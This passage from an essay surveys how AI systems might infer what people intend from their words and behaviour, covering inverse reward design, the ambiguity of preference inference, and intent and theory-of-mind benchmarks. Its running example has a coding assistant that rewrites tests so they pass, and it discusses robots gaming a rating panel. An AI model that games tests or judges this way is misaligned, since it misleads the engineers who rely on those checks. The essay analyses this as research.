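Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule. Their robot draws a sample of possible true weights from its beliefs and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across that sample. This makes sense if the prior is uninformative. If lava seems as likely to earn 100 points as to lose 100, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will take the shortcut through it. In their simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when nobody had given it a way to recognise lava. But they point out that it would also avoid a giant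 pot of gold if the engineer hadn't thought of gold. A robot with a better prior could tell lava from gold, and text could help supply that prior because people have written a great deal about both.

They also tested a case closer to the billing software. The robot has two sensors that agree about the terrain everywhere in the design environment, and the reward function uses only one of them. In the test environment, lava registers as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot heads for a target that registers as one on both sensors, because a reward function based on the other sensor would have worked just as well in Alice's design environment. Similarly, an engineer who rewards a test run with no failures may be picturing an assistant that cannot edit the tests. For that assistant, "no failures" and "the program works" reward nearly the same behaviour. An assistant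 that can edit the tests should consider that the engineer may have wanted either.

To reason like this, the assistant has to know what the engineer was picturing, which she may never have written down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method can't be expected to work if the prior rules out anything close to the true reward, and that their model of the engineer's errors is simple. They plan to study designers who make systematic mistakes.

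### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Systematic mistakes are a serious problem. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that pragmatic inference in people can be thought of as an everyday form of inverse reinforcement learning.

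Even someone who makes no mistakes can leave her goals unclear. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, note that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that watching the same person in sufficiently different environments can narrow down the reward, provided her decisions are slightly random in a particular way. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead estimates a probability distribution over the reward functions that might explain a language model's behaviour, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that the evidence leaves the question open.

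In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that allowing for a person's mistakes makes it much harder to infer their preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour, *p*(*R*). The planner contains the person's forgetfulness, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

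The programmer who insists that the test with the out-of-date tax rate must pass may want correct bills and not have noticed that the rate has changed. She may also want wrong bills and be acting sensibly to get them, or she may not care about bills and give such instructions regardless of what she wants. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly what she did. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

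Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Any explanation that fits must yield the person's behaviour once we apply the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour.
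2. Some silly explanations are barely longer than that description. One is that she wants nothing and always behaves this way. Another is that at every moment she wants precisely to do what she does.
3. A sensible explanation has to say what she wants and also how forgetful and biased she is, and this probably makes it longer.
4. Given any sensible explanation, we can reverse both halves and suppose that she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. This fits equally well and is about as short.

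The third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the fourth step holds for any ordinary language and is bad enough by itself, because a system that picked the reversed explanation would work against her.

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone.

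### The octopus and the missing assumptions

Bender and Koller's octopus also faces data that fit too many explanations, but in Julian Michael's version, a little time on shore fixes much of that. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can already watch the programmer at her desk, knows how the world works and can predict everything the programmer will do, but still can't separate the programmer's goals from errors without further assumptions.

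This particular obstacle therefore doesn't come from learning from text, and cameras and robot bodies wouldn't remove it. It is also a problem for Guerzhoy's suggestion that the octopus could choose the simplest theory that explains the messages. That might work for the tides, but the octopus can't work out from simplicity alone whether A asks for a weapon because she wants to survive.

Text might supply the missing normative assumptions. Bug reports, advice columns and novels are full of sentences like "she forgot that the rate had changed", and the people who wrote them were already applying those assumptions. A model that learns to predict such sentences has to learn, at least roughly, which goals and mistakes people attribute to one another.

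The proof applies to writing too, because writing is behaviour. If the programmer writes "I want correct bills", the reversed explanation still fits, since someone who wanted wrong bills and always got things backwards would write the same. No amount of text can therefore refute the reversed explanation. But an assistant only needs to favour the explanation that people would favour, and people's writing shows which one that is. The extra assumption can then be very short: act on the goals that people would attribute to the principal. Somebody has to build that in, presumably through post-training, because learning to predict the next word doesn't by itself make a model act on anyone's goals.

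This doesn't help where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. In such cases, text contains several sets of assumptions, and the assistant would have to know which set its principal holds. The programmer's case is easier because hardly anyone thinks a billing department wants incorrect bills.

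### Language models as a source of priors

Early systems that inferred rewards from language had little access to such knowledge. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports that a model with some built-in pragmatic inference learned from people's free-form comments nearly as well as humans did. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used a flight-booking game. One player had secret preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and told an assistant which of three flights to book. The assistant had to work out the preferences well enough to choose correctly from new sets of flights.

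A player who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may care about the airline, since she named it, and may also like expensive flights if the one she chose is expensive. Lin and colleagues built a Bayesian listener, similar to the one above, that used both her words and her choice as evidence of her preferences. It chose the best new flight 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A version that used her words only to identify the flight got 52.8%, and one that treated them only as a description of her preferences got 57.8%.

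Lin and colleagues assigned the preferences at random, so a player was as likely to want a high price as a low one. They therefore gave their listener a uniform prior, which was correct for the game but would be odd for real travellers. They suggest later work could use people's real preferences and a more natural prior, for example that people tend to like cheaper flights.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, proposed that training on internet text gives large language models "commonsense priors about human behavior", and used GPT-3 as a reward function. A user describes what she wants, in words or by example. After each round of a game, GPT-3 takes a description of what the learning system did and outputs whether the system met the user's objective. That output becomes the reward.

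In one game, a player can accept or reject a proposed split of money, and each simulated user had a threshold, such as rejecting anything under 30%. The prompt never stated the threshold. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, while the classifier, which couldn't read the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average. So the prior helped GPT-3 use an explanation but couldn't replace one. This seems reasonable, since nobody could guess a stranger's threshold from one example.

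The systems Kwon and colleagues trained this way were on average 35% more accurate than the baselines across three tasks. The version of GPT-3 they used already had some fine-tuning on instructions, so the result doesn't isolate what the model learned from raw text. The same is true of the newer models below.

A language model can also play the part of the speaker in the Bayesian calculation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD that keeps a list, in ordinary language, of goals the user might have. It prompts a model to role-play the user under each goal, estimates how likely that user would be to say what the real user said, and updates the probabilities of the goals. In the programmer's case, it would compare how likely the model is to write "make the failing tests pass" when playing someone who wants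 a repair and when playing someone who wants a deletion. Nobody has to list the alternative messages or choose α by hand, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the model represents programmers.

### Turning words into rewards

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a path and gives a command that leaves out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the command, the path as a table of numbers, and the shortest path for comparison, and asked what the speaker meant. Its suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time, and it usually made only one suggestion. A random guess would be right about a third of the time when the object was missing and about half the time when the relation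 was missing.

In this experiment, the path supplied the information missing from the words. GPT-5 received the path as numbers in its written context, so it didn't need a camera to use it. Hwang and colleagues also used a language model to mark which measurements matter for a given instruction, so that the robot would learn to ignore the rest. With clear instructions, this let the robot learn a person's preferences from up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method.

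Two other systems also use language models. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a single Bayesian update to combine what a person says with how she physically corrects a robot. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write a reward function as code, based on recorded behaviour, and improve it over many rounds.

The most direct way to test whether a model can turn words into rewards is to have it write a reward function for a described behaviour, train a robot on it and look at the result. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated four-legged robots in *ROOT*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward function, the robot trains on it, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches videos of the robot and describes what is wrong. Claude then revises the reward using a record of all earlier attempts. The system was tested on three unusual gaits, with accuracy measuring roughly how well the robot's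 footfalls matched the requested gait. Average accuracy was 51.2% for the full system, 10.7% without the record of attempts, and 1.9% without either the record or the videos.

The last figure, 1.9%, shows how much ROOT depends on its own parts. It doesn't show that a model can't tell what people want from a description alone. The same study includes Text2Reward, an older method that writes rewards from the description of the task and the robot. With the same Claude model, it averaged 49.6% over the three gaits, almost the same as the full ROOT system. It reached 67.8% on a canter and 65.2% on a sideways crab-crawl, where the full system got 70.5% and 47.7%.

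Visual feedback seems to have helped more with how the movement looked. A panel of three other models watched videos of the robots and rated the full system higher than Text2Reward on all three gaits. Human judges preferred the full system to the pooled alternatives in 51% to 63% of comparisons. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from having a model watch robots handle objects. The robots succeeded about as often as those trained by other methods, but followed the instructions much more closely.

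A bad result in these experiments doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the request. The description of the canter states the order in which the legs should move, so the model had little left to infer about it. The hard part is predicting what a robot will learn to do when it maximises a given formula. An assistant could know exactly what its principal wants and still write a reward function that produces different behaviour, as Alice did.

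### What natural language has that objective functions lack

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an AI system can't robustly share people's values unless people can communicate with it in language. One of LaCroix's arguments is that delegating a task can go wrong even if the principal and the agent want the same outcome. Suppose one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it. They will usually lose unless some information passes between them. LaCroix argues that language is uniquely good at passing information because it is *compositional*, meaning that speakers can combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger ones, to be as specific as they like.

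The other argument is that an AI system's "values" are still as brittle as the rules in early AI programs. Programmers wrote those rules by hand, and the programs broke down when the world didn't match them. Machine learning removed most of the handwritten rules for behaviour, but engineers still write the objective function by hand. LaCroix doubts that learning rewards from behaviour will fix this, because behaviour is ambiguous and people don't act optimally. Learning from behaviour is also slower than asking people what they want.

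Reward functions are written in code, which is compositional like English, so whatever objective functions lack must be something else. An engineer can nest one condition inside another and be as specific as she likes, often more specific than she could be in English.

The rigidity of a specification comes more from how a system uses it than from the language it is written in. LaCroix is right that objective functions are rigid when a system maximises them, but sentences are also rigid when a system takes them literally. An assistant that changes the expected values in the tests follows its English instruction as rigidly as the robot that drives into lava follows its reward function. Inverse reward design makes a reward function more flexible without rewriting it, by treating it as evidence of what the designer intended.

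One advantage of natural language is that it has words for things nobody knows how to measure. Kwon and colleagues mention a user who wants a "versatile" negotiator, a quality with no obvious formula. Their method lets her put the word in the objective and uses a language model as the judge. The judge can be wrong, though. In the *ROOT* study, one method produced a robot that scored 0% for accuracy when asked to trot, yet the panel of models rated it 3.94 out of 5 on average. A robot trained to maximize that panel's ratings could have learned to do something other than trot.

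The experiments support a weaker version of the thesis, which LaCroix also states, that language is highly valuable for conveying values, but none of them shows that it is strictly necessary. Lin and colleagues' listener did better when it treated a request as a description of preferences as well as a choice of flight. Hwang and colleagues' robot needed more than language, since "Stay away" was of little use to it without the demonstration.

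LaCroix sees no cause for optimism in large language models, partly because of Bender and Koller's argument that form alone doesn't yield meaning. But LaCroix also allows that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some of these problems. If so, the programmer needs a model that reliably infers her intent from her words, and researchers can measure how reliably a model does this.

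## Whether text-trained models infer what speakers intend

People write for a purpose, and a reader who knows the purpose can better guess what comes next. Someone selling a used car describes its faults differently from someone who wants a refund for it. A model that learns to predict text might therefore learn to work out what writers want, even though nobody has labelled the text with their intentions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) sets out this argument in detail and reviews the evidence available at the time.

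### Why prediction might require a model of the writer

Andreas assumes a simple account of how text comes about, and the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be.
2. These lead the writer to form a communicative intention, and the intention leads to an utterance.
3. The training data contain only the utterances. As a whole they are full of contradictions, because writers disagree, but a single document usually has one writer and is fairly consistent.
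4. So a model can predict the rest of a document better if it infers from the beginning what kind of writer is behind it, and then predicts what such a writer would say next.

For example, to continue a text that argues that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to infer, at least roughly, what else a person with this unusual belief would believe. Most people's views on rutabagas are little help in predicting that.

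Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. This is Julian Michael's point about latent variables, applied to writers. Andreas's claim doesn't require the model to have intentions of its own.

To illustrate the argument, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, no reader could do much better, because an author who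 believes both sets will occasionally draw the first five propositions from only one. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas found similar results for real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron in the model predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad, and holding that neuron at a high or low value made the model write positive or negative reviews. With an ordinary prompt, later models answered 38% of a set of misleading questions truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

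Shallow cues could explain much of this. The encyclopedia network only has to track which set the propositions come from. Words like "love" and "refund" predict a review's rating, and conspiracy theories tend to appear near other conspiracy theories. Andreas allows that a purely syntactic model might explain some of the findings. This hardly matters in the encyclopedia, where an author is only a set of propositions. But "make the failing tests pass" has the same words whether the programmer wants the code fixed or the tests deleted. To test whether a model has inferred an intent, researchers need to separate the intent from the words that usually go with it.

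### Reading intent off a model's activations

Alex Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tried to do this with a probe. (This is not the Kwon who used GPT-3 as a reward function.) In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of a message end with the same words, which announce the birdhouse and say it works now. They differ only at the beginning, where the writer either is proud and doesn't usually share their work or asks for bluntness.

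The probe reads the model's activations just before the model starts to reply. Kwon wrote each intent in eight different ways, trained the probe on seven of them and tested it on the eighth. As a control, a "bag-of-words" classifier, which uses only which words a message contains, took the same test and scored 0.48, about the same as a coin toss. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at the sixth layer and 1.00 at the twenty-fourth. It also reached 1.00 on five other post-trained models.

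The most important result for text-only systems is that the probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of two of these models, which had no post-training. Kwon concludes that models learn to represent this intent while learning to predict text, rather than during post-training.

The bag-of-words control is limited because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, while a language model's word vectors typically place such words close together. A probe might therefore work on a new phrasing only because the new words have similar vectors to the old ones. A classifier that used averaged word vectors would be a better control.

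The writers in these messages also more or less state what they want, so Kwon wrote others in which they don't. Someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, and someone who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. On the six post-trained models, the probe identified these unstated intents with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, against 0.65 for the bag of words. Inferring an unstated intent is closer to the programmer's case, but the base models' 0.99 was for stated intents, so it doesn't show that training on text alone is enough for the harder inference.

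Messages about birthday presents are also warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probe might be detecting warmth. To check, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.5 for guessing. So the Qwen model seems to represent intent separately from tone, but much of what the probe learned on the Llama model didn't carry over to neutral messages. In another test, the writer had a problem and wanted either sympathy or a solution, again without saying which. The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the bag of words.

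Even a perfect probe shows only that a simple classifier can separate two groups of messages once somebody has labelled them, and any consistent difference between the groups is enough for that. Like Cheng and Cotterell's decoder, the probe learned from labels that a text-only learner doesn't get. The probe also can't show that the model uses the information.

### Represented and honoured intent

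To find out whether the models used the information, Kwon looked at their replies. When people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B honoured that intent only 65% of the time. Otherwise it offered unrequested feedback, even though the probe could identify people's intent perfectly. Two other models honoured the intent 57% and 60% of the time, and the remaining three between 82% and 93%.

Kwon then tried steering, adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. The vector came from a classifier trained to separate the two intents. Adding this vector raised Qwen2.5-3B's figure from 65% to 98%, and the other two low-scoring models reached 85% and 95%. Kwon also tried 48 random vectors of the same length on two of the models, and none had as large an effect.

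This shows that the vector affects the replies, but the reason is less clear. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% on another. The vector may have made the models treat these writers as people who wanted praise, or it may just have suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation by pointing out that the vector is almost at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. I don't think this rules it out, since two quite different vectors can affect the same behaviour. When the choice was between sympathy and solutions, random vectors worked as well as the learned one, which Kwon reports as a failure.

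When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the writer wanted, its score rose to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it from 65% to 45%, apparently because the model took this as a reason to offer more help. Post-training had probably given the model a strong habit of offering feedback. If so, a bad reply is weak evidence that a model has failed to work out what someone wants. These models were fairly small, though, and the larger ones mostly did better by default.

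### Changing the wording or the request

Another way to separate intent from words is to reword a request, as Ohmer and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) uses rewording to measure how well a model understands intent. In one example, a traveller asks for the fastest way to Terminal B. Asking for a shortcut because a flight is boarding expresses the same goal, while asking how crowded the terminal is expresses a different one. A model that understands should respond to the change of goal and ignore the change of wording.

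Kunievsky and Evans divide the variance of a model's answers into a share due to intent, a share due to phrasing, and a remainder that appears even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose we ask how long a delivery round with four stops will take, and how long one with eight will take, phrasing each question in two ways. The average answers are 90 and 110 minutes for four stops, and 190 and 210 for eight. Repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 400.

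1. The averages for the two intents are 100 and 200, which gives a variance of 2,500.
2. Within each intent, the two phrasings are 10 minutes either side of the average, which gives a variance of 100.
3. The total is 2,500 + 100 + 400 = 3,000. Intent therefore accounts for 83% of the variance, phrasing for 3% and the remainder for 13%.

Kunievsky and Evans used 24 questions about everyday estimates, with 12 intents each, and paraphrased the questions by translating them through several languages and back into English. They collected almost 1.8 million answers from five models. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in answers from the two smallest models, which had 3 and 8 billion parameters, and around 50% for the other three. A 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as one with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, mainly because the small models'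 answers hardly followed the question at all.

These figures are weaker evidence about communicative intent than the title suggests. The 12 intents for a question come from filling in different values, such as a different income in a question about tax, so a change of intent always changes the wording. The size of the intent share also depends on how far apart the chosen values are. The method measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same shares. It would usefully show whether an assistant treats two wordings of the programmer's request alike, but not whether the assistant can tell that she means something different by the same words today.

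All five models had post-training. Kunievsky and Evans suspect that differences in this training explain some of the differences between models, so we can't tell from their results what text alone provides.

### Implicature and indirect requests

Tests of implicature directly measure whether a model can infer what a speaker meant. In 2023, Ruis and colleagues gave models a question and an indirect answer and asked whether the answer meant yes or no. If someone asks a programmer whether she is coming to lunch and she says her code is still failing its tests, she means no. Researchers still use this test, for example in *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to reason about what a speaker could have said instead.

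Models' training data may include tests that have been public for years, along with the answers, so high scores on those tests are hard to interpret and new material is better evidence. For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) assembled 271 implicatures, some from existing data sets and some from news articles and recorded telephone conversations. Models had to say whether the implied statement was true or false, so guessing would give 50%.

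GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored 81% on invented two-line exchanges, and people scored 91%. On the telephone conversations, people scored 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. All the other large models did worse than chance. That is surprisingly poor, but the comparison is not quite fair. People rated how likely each statement was, and their answer counted as correct if the rating was above their own average. Models had to call the statement true, so a model may well answer "false" when a statement is probable but the speaker didn't say it. The test also included only 50 telephone conversations.

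Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then removed the conversation and asked about the implied statement alone. Two of the models still got every item right in the group where "some" implies "not all". They could have done this without leaked answers, because "not all" is usually a safe guess whatever the speaker said.

Grice's test for an implicature was whether the speaker could cancel it, and the study uses the same test. Someone who says they live close to the golf course suggests that they play golf there, but can cancel the suggestion by adding that the house takes up all their time. On the telephone conversations, the best model lowered its estimate of how likely the suggestion was after such a remark 84% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But it both accepted the original suggestion and then lowered its estimate only 40% of the time, compared with 72% for people. So the models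 were fairly good at responding to a cancellation, but much worse at inferring the suggestion in the first place.

*DRInQ* (2026) varies the context around an utterance to see whether models change their interpretation. On its 400 hardest items, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o both scored 62%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%. These numbers understate what the models can do, because one reason for including an item was that models and people had disagreed about it.

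Indirect requests are closer to what an assistant has to deal with. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) tests whether models that process sound, and in some cases video, can tell when a person wants something from them. Questions, commands and complaints not meant for the assistant often triggered a response, at a rate 11.5 percentage points above the average for scenes without a real request. When people only hinted at what they wanted, the models scored 7 to 8 points below average. Since the models both respond to speech not meant for them and miss hints, they probably rely on whether something *sounds* like a request. Critics of Andreas's argument would expect such a shallow cue, although these models had much more than text to learn from.

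### False beliefs

Working out what people want often requires knowing what they believe. The programmer who insists that a test with an out-of-date tax rate must pass believes the rate is current. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and study it with stories about false beliefs. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. A reader who follows the story knows that David will look for it in the garage.

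Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 versions of such stories to 41 open models, including base models. They compared the probabilities of the two places as the next word instead of asking questions, which is a fair way to test a model that has only learned to continue text. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities clearly depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best models, one of which was a base model, chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models tended to do better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference.

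This is the clearest behavioural evidence about text-only training, and it is mixed. Text alone can teach a model something about how beliefs depend on what people have seen, but the average accuracy of 56.4% is not far above chance. None of these models is near the current frontier. Trott's team wrote the stories for an earlier study to keep them out of the models' training data, but the stories have been public since 2023. If any of the models saw them in training, it doesn't seem to have helped much.

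The study also found that models were more likely to choose the place where the object used to be when the last sentence said what a character "thinks" than when it said where the character looks. People often write "thinks" when somebody is mistaken, so a model can learn this shallow cue from word patterns. But human readers showed the same bias to about the same degree, so relying on the cue doesn't distinguish models from people.

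Commercial models do much better on simple stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%, whereas adults' own knowledge of the true location influenced their answers. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to bring about beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms, rather than answer questions about beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its results depended more than theirs on the setting, such as a hotel or a hospital.

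Models still do badly on harder stories. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Many older questions of this kind have a shortcut. In one well-known test, 85% of the four-layer questions had the same answer as a simpler question, or as the question of where the object really was. The paper used new stories in which each layer depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of one-layer questions correctly but 32.5% of four-layer questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16%. People answered about 9% of questions with four or five layers correctly, though they couldn't reread the stories.

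An assistant will rarely need four layers, but it may well need two. If the programmer doesn't mention the discount scheme because she thinks the assistant already knows about it, the assistant has to consider what she thinks it knows. With two layers, GPT-6 Sol scored 62%, and the other three leading models scored between 33% and 49%. These scores don't mean that assistants misread people half the time, because the stories contain far more twists than a normal request and the models had to answer without step-by-step prompting.

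### Base models compared with post-trained models

The leading models were trained on ratings and tasks as well as text, so only base models can show what text alone can teach. Ruis and colleagues found in 2023 that, of the models they tested, only those fine-tuned on examples of instructions did clearly better than chance at implicature. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) also cites later work in which instruction-tuned models beat their base versions. These results look like evidence that text alone isn't enough.

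Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* that the 2023 result relied on a choice between yes and no, which is a crude test, and that most of the successful models were commercial ones whose training is not public. They therefore compared open models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after fine-tuning on example responses, and after further training on which of two responses people prefer. The models had to explain what a speaker intended. In one example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?", and one person answers plainly while another replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten.

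Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6, and models that had completed all three stages generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the fully trained version of one 7-billion-parameter model over its base version 89% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have some pragmatic ability and that post-training adds to it.

But a good score here also requires a clear explanation, and writing one is a large part of what post-training teaches. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, which people then checked, so a base model also loses marks if it doesn't write like an assistant. The two studies that require no explanation found no clear difference between base and post-trained models. Kwon's probe did about equally well on both for stated intents, and Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction tuning on false beliefs.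 The tasks differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that post-training does more to help a model express or use what it has inferred than to make the inference possible.

A study with made-up languages gives a somewhat less favourable picture of base models. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave five models the rules of a fictional language, without examples, and asked them to write in it. The rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that relied only on familiar word sequences would get them wrong. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. The one base model also shifted towards the rules, but less than the others did. Because the study included only one base model, and it came from a different family, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to post-training.

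A base model may also pick up some of the effects of human ratings without being trained on them directly. Recent web text includes a lot of writing by chatbots that developers trained on those ratings.

There is even less evidence about images. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests whether models can interpret an indirect request when only a picture shows the situation. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) used a game in which players describe abstract shapes to each other. Without the pictures, models that had no earlier rounds to draw on fell to about chance, though one model usually did better without the pictures. Both studies change what a model sees when it answers, but not its training data. To find out whether training on images helps a model understand what people want, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, add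 pictures for only one, and give both the same written requests.

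## Instructions that leave the intention open

Researchers who test whether models can infer what someone meant need a right answer to score against, so they use cases in which the speaker meant something definite. Many real instructions are less definite, because the person may not have thought about the situation the assistant runs into or may not have decided what she wants.

### Unstated intentions and missing ones

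On the day a discount scheme ends, a programmer who wants its tests removed tells the assistant to "make the failing tests pass". Her intent is definite, but the instruction doesn't convey it. The assistant can recover it from the change log or by asking her.

Suppose the assistant repairs the program and discovers that the same fault has overcharged 300 customers since March. The programmer wants correct bills, but she has never thought about the bills already sent, because she didn't know any were wrong. She has no intention about them for the assistant to recover. If it does anything about the old bills, it has to extend her goal to a case she hasn't considered.

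When the programmer hears about the overcharge, she tells her colleagues. The finance department wants to credit customers on their next bill, and customer support wants to refund them straight away, so the company has no settled goal on this point. An assistant that had read every message ever written at the company might predict who will win the argument, but somebody with authority still has to decide. One person can also lack a settled goal, for example if the programmer hasn't decided whether a bill should show the discount on a separate line.

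Only the discount case involves recovering an intention. Cheng and Cotterell calculated their ceiling by assuming that the speaker has a meaning in mind. If the speaker has none, extra context can't reveal one.

The line between an unstated intention and an unconsidered case isn't sharp. The programmer has probably never thought about whether the assistant might email its test bills to real customers, yet it seems natural to say that she intends it not to, because her goals and ordinary good sense leave only one plausible answer. Her goal also suggests that something should be done about the overcharged customers, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct the records, write to the customers or pay them. A rough test is whether she would have to think before answering if the assistant asked her what to do.

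### Contracts with gaps

Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every contingency, and they write that contracts between people are usually, "and maybe necessarily", incomplete. Nobody can list everything that might happen, and a reward function has the same kind of gaps, as when Alice's didn't cover lava.

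People manage to work under incomplete contracts because they rely on more than the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to an external structure that supports the contract, including law, custom and shared ideas of what is reasonable. An accountant whose contract doesn't mention overcharged customers knows to tell her employer about them rather than send refunds on her own authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could connect a contract with this structure the way people do.

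A system trained only on text may be fairly well placed to infer what its role allows it to do without asking, because statutes, court judgments and staff handbooks record much of this for existing jobs. But a particular programmer's company may do things differently from most, and the system also has to know which job its own position resembles. People have had only a few years to work out what a coding assistant may do without asking, compared with centuries for an accountant.

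### What a system might track

An assistant that extends a goal needs to know what it is trying to be faithful to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several candidates. A system aligned with instructions does what its principal tells it to do, and one aligned with expressed intentions does what she intends it to do. Instructions and expressed intentions correspond roughly to standing meaning and communicative intent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the other candidates as revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, and informed preferences are roughly what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Her interests are what is good for her.

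These can all differ for one request. The programmer insists that the test with the out-of-date tax rate must pass, so a program that passes it is both what she asks for and what she intends. If she habitually approves changes without reading them, her behaviour suggests that she prefers speed to accuracy. If she had known that the rate had changed, she would have preferred a corrected test. It may be in her interest to have a colleague check the change, even though she finds reviews tedious.

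Gabriel gives two reasons why tracking intentions isn't enough. An intention can be faulty even if the person expresses it clearly, as with the tax rate. An artificial agent also has to make sound decisions in unforeseen situations, where its operator may have no well-formed intention, as with the overcharged customers.

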